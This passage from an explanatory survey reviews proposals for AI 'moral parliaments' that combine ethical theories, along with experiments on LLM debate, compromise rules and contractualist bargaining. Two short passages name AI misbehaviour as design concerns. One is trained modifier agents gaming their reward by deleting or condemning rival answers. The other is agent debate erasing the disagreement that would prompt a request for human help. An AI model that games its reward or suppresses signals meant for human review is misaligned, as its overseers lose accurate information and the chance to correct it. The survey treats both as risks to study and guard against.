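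In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks gives an example in which utilitarianism has 40% of the delegates, Kantianism has 30%, and virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do, has the other 30%. The utilitarian delegates might want to replace humanity with digital minds that use resources more efficiently. The Kantian delegates would oppose this but would not care about improving human welfare. The two groups could therefore agree to keep humans and maximise their welfare.

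The utilitarians would accept the deal only if they expected it to be better than refusing. Suppose that, on their theory, replacing humanity scores 100 and its bare survival scores 0, and that without a deal all the other delegates would vote for bare survival. If the delegates expect proportional chances voting, refusing is worth 40 points to the utilitarians, so they would accept only if a world of thriving humans scored more than 40. Utilitarians who valued digital minds far above any human future would refuse. Hendrycks claims only that the parliament would probably make catastrophes less likely.

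As with surveys, these proposals also leave open what the numbers represent, in this case the seats. Hendrycks allots seats by how likely people think each theory is to be true, so a seat represents a probability. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a parliament of stakeholders who hold different moral views, where a seat is a share in a compromise.

### Writing, revising and scoring answers

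Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler (2023), in *Automated Parliaments*, turned the idea into a design for answering questions. Each delegate represents one theory and contains three models: a generator, a modifier and an evaluator. The system would work as follows:

1. Each delegate's generator writes an answer that fits its theory.
2. The delegates sit in an imaginary circle. Each modifier revises the previous delegate's answer, moving it towards its own theory while trying to keep it acceptable to the others.
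3. The answers keep moving round the circle until every delegate has revised every answer except its own.
4. Each evaluator scores every final answer from 0 (completely at odds with its theory) to 1 (completely in line with it).
5. The system multiplies the scores by the credences, adds them up and gives the answer with the highest total.

In one illustration, twenty people on a desert island have to share limited food. The deontological generator proposes equal shares. The utilitarian modifier changes this to shares based on how many calories each person says they need, and the virtue ethics modifier adds that nobody should lie about their needs.

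Ouwerx and colleagues planned to train the generators and modifiers by reinforcement learning. A generator would learn from its own evaluator's score for its first draft. A modifier's reward would depend on its own evaluator's score and on the total from all the evaluators, with a bonus for producing the leading answer. The modifier would get the full bonus only if its own evaluator's score passed a threshold, so that it could not succeed just by scoring well with the other delegates' evaluators. They worried that a modifier with full editing rights might delete an answer and start again, and that one limited to adding text might call the existing answer immoral and recommend its own.

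The delegates are supposed to believe that proportional chances voting will decide, but the fifth step contains no ballot. It is MEC with every theory's scores on a scale from 0 to 1, so it depends on an intertheoretic comparison. The scores that people assigned to two of the example answers show how much this matters:

| Answer | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Virtue ethics | Total at equal credences |
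|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice one life to save many | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.63 |
| Do not sacrifice one life to save five | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.53 |

If these were the final answers to one question, the system would recommend the sacrifice. Lowering the first virtue ethics score from 0.8 to 0.4 would reverse the result, and virtue ethics doesn't determine which number is right. Some other scores are also doubtful. For example, the answer that humans may eat meat gets 0.7 under utilitarianism, but a version that counted animals equally would presumably score it much lower.

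### The parts that exist

Ouwerx and colleagues built only the evaluators. They showed three chatbots (Claude, Bard and ChatGPT) 40 answers with human-chosen scores for each theory, then asked them to score 20 more. The squared errors added up to 2.98 for Claude, 3.39 for Bard and 3.78 for ChatGPT. When the chatbots scored the answers without examples, giving one number for all three theories, the errors were 4.60, 12.23 and 10.6.

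This comparison favours the parliament from the start, because a single number cannot match three different scores. One test answer, which says that even harmless lies are wrong, has human scores of 1, 0.1 and 0.8. The best single number is their average, about 0.63, which still gives a total squared error of 0.45. The evaluators' accuracy is more informative. Their typical error was between 0.22 and 0.25, which could easily reverse a gap of 0.1 like the one in the table. The generators, the modifiers, their training and a comparison with My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option all remained proposals.

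Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, built a simpler system that is complete but involves no negotiation. They trained three copies of a small language model on examples labelled for utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, and gave the theories equal weight because philosophers support them in roughly equal numbers. They call their rule MEC, but it is variance voting, because it divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation over the available actions. With two actions and three equally weighted theories, this is equivalent to a majority vote.

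On a test of everyday moral judgements, the three models were right 76.5%, 71.5% and 77.1% of the time, and the combined system was right 82.3% of the time. This improvement may have little to do with ethics, since a majority vote among any three classifiers with those accuracies would be right about 84% of the time if their mistakes were independent. The test also left out moral dilemmas, where the choice of rule matters most. The utilitarian training data were also imperfect, because they rated only the well-being of the person described, not that of everyone affected.

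Three doctoral students in philosophy compared the system with Delphi, a model trained on ordinary people's moral judgements. They accepted 14 of the system's 16 verdicts and 13 of Delphi's. Two of the three thought neither system would help a non-expert think through a moral question, because neither gives reasons.

*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) describes a more recent system in which agents debate by exchanging challenges and rebuttals. The adjudicator applies a single ethical system rather than rival theories, and weighs it against a system of logic.

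### How discussion shifts moral judgements

In a moral parliament, a theory's influence should come from its seats and the deals its delegates make. If the delegates are language models, discussion may also change their moral judgements. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji et al., 2025) tested this with six models: GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ. In one condition, a model working alone rated how acceptable a decision in a moral dilemma was, from 1 to 7. In the other, two or three copies discussed the dilemma for six rounds, aiming for consensus, and then gave private ratings.

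After discussion, the copies were more willing to accept harming one person to help a larger number. In dilemmas about direct personal harm, such as pushing someone to their death, discussion multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by about 1.8 (a shift of 0.59 in log-odds). For example, a model with a 30% chance of rating an act above the midpoint would have a 44% chance after discussion. Ratings did not change significantly in dilemmas about less direct harm, such as flipping a switch.

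The shift for individual models ranged from 0.57 for GPT-4.1 to 1.65 for Gemma 3. A shift of 1.65 would raise the same 30% chance to 69%. GPT-4.1's shift was significant only in groups of three.

Human groups also become more utilitarian, which a recent study traced to greater sensitivity to consequences. The reasons seem to vary between language models. On one questionnaire, five of the six models became more willing to accept harm as a means to an end. The evidence on impartiality is unclear, because Keshmirian and colleagues report an overall increase but their separate estimates for five of the six models are negative.

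A similar shift could undermine a parliament whose seats are fixed by credence. Suppose 40 utilitarian and 60 deontological delegates are deciding whether to push a man in front of a trolley. If discussion converts 11 of the deontologists, pushing wins by 51 votes to 49, even though the agent's credence in utilitarianism is still 40%. Deontological delegates might reasonably vote for pushing in exchange for something more important by their own theory's standards, but here they would get nothing in return.

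The copies in the experiment had no assigned theories, so it does not show that this would happen. Keshmirian and colleagues suggest giving agents starting positions in future studies, which might strengthen or weaken the effect. Meanwhile, a designer could fix each theory's scores before the discussion and reject any vote that those scores and the agreed deals cannot explain. The separate evaluators in Ouwerx and colleagues' design offer some protection of this kind, because they score the final answers but do not help revise them.

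Using copies of one model for every delegate may also make debate less useful. *TRACE* (2026), a framework for making AI agents' reasoning easier to audit, treats a debate between such copies as roughly equivalent to a single agent because their beliefs are so strongly correlated. This is a modelling assumption, but a plausible one.

Mixing models brings its own biases, because a theory's success might depend on which model represents it. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated 1,000 posts by people asking whether they had behaved badly. Before discussion, GPT-4.1 cleared the poster of blame in 79% to 85% of cases, Claude in about 55% and Gemini in 51% to 52%. The models also differed in how they revised their verdicts during debate.

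Debate could also interfere with requests for human help. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), which is not about ethics, found that one round of debate between agents removed the disagreement that might have revealed a wrong decision. A parliament that asked a person for help only if its delegates still disagreed after debating might rarely ask. Recording their disagreement before the debate would be safer.

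### How people judge compromises

If language models are going to propose compromises, it helps to know which ones people find reasonable. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, compared two rules, adding up everyone's benefits and multiplying them as in the Nash product. Participants in the United States imagined that a health department was choosing between three proposals affecting three groups of equal size. In one example, the proposals reduced the cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

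| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The second proposal has the highest sum and the third has the highest Nash product. In such cases, most people chose the proposal with the highest Nash product. With numbers alone, 116 of 216 responses (54%) matched the Nash product and 37 (17%) matched the sum. The rest were for the remaining proposal.

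Charts made the preference stronger. With a chart showing the sum as an area, 76% of responses matched the Nash product and 12% matched the sum, even though such a chart might be expected to favour the sum. People also preferred the Nash product to maximising the benefit of the worst-off group, and to versions of the sum that penalised inequality wherever the two rules disagreed.

This is good evidence about compromises between groups of people, but weaker evidence about compromises between theories. All benefits in a scenario were in the same unit, such as dollars or days, so participants never had to convert between scales. Fairness is also more clearly relevant to groups of patients than to theories. Participants were asked for the "best compromise", which may have encouraged them to look for an even division. Moore and colleagues note that the same formulas can combine one person's conflicting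 values, but that the assumptions behind the formulas may differ in that case.

The researchers gave the same problems to language models. GPT-4, the most capable they tested, favoured the Nash product even more strongly than people did when the rules disagreed. But on the main set of problems, it was less reliable than people when both rules picked the same proposal. People with a chart chose that proposal 64% to 76% of the time, while GPT-4 did better than chance only when the prompt explained the steps of the Nash product. On a second set with more varied numbers, GPT-4 beat chance with every prompt. Smaller models performed closer to chance. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its errors are weak evidence about current models, but they show that a model can appear to favour a rule without applying it consistently.

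The choice between these two rules may also matter less often than the experiment suggests. Moore and colleagues applied both to Value Kaleidoscope, a data set that lists values for and against various actions. The two rules gave different verdicts in 1,521 of 98,694 cases, or about 1.5%.

### Deciding when to bargain

Simulating a negotiation for every decision would be slow and take a lot of computation. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin et al., 2025) proposes that an AI system simulate one only when a case's stakes or novelty justify the effort. In routine cases, the system would follow ordinary rules. Contractualism is the view that people should act on terms that everyone affected could agree to, and Levine and colleagues regard ordinary rules as quick approximations of such terms.

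The study tested the idea on 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a colleague's protected file when the colleague cannot be reached. Following the usual rule gave the right answer in the easy half of the cases. In the hard half, breaking the rule would benefit everyone, including the person it normally protects. Four models received prompts to apply rules, simulate a negotiation, or first choose between those two methods. A fourth prompt asked only for a decision.

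Rule-following used little text but often failed on the hard cases. Simulated bargaining was almost always right but used the most text. Models that chose a method first used an intermediate amount of text and generally did well. Levine and colleagues wrote the correct answers themselves, using the verdict of an ideal bargain in the hard cases. The near-perfect score for bargaining therefore shows that the models could carry out the method, but it does not show that the method's verdicts were morally right.

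They also propose choosing the method that maximises the expected Nash product minus the cost of reaching the decision. This brings back the problem of units. Suppose bargaining would raise the product from 4 to 5 at a cost of 2. The gain is smaller than the cost, so bargaining is not worthwhile. But if one party's benefits are measured in units a tenth the size, the product rises from 40 to 50 at the same cost, and bargaining becomes worthwhile even though only the units have changed. For people, a shared measure of welfare might solve this.

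A parliament of theories would also have difficulty deciding when to meet. Ordering a beef sandwich is a routine, low-stakes choice under many theories and a serious wrong under others. If the system used only the majority's view of the stakes, the minority's delegates would never get to bargain. One solution is to let any delegate call a meeting, perhaps by giving up some influence over other decisions, so that it does not call one every time.

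Levine and colleagues describe two current training methods that use written principles. In constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its answers using a document of desired behaviour and ethical principles, then trains on the results. In deliberative alignment, a model learns to reason about written policies before it answers. As they describe them, neither method assigns credences to moral theories or includes a rule for combining the theories' verdicts. Unless the written principles supply such a rule, the model has to use its own judgement when the principles conflict.
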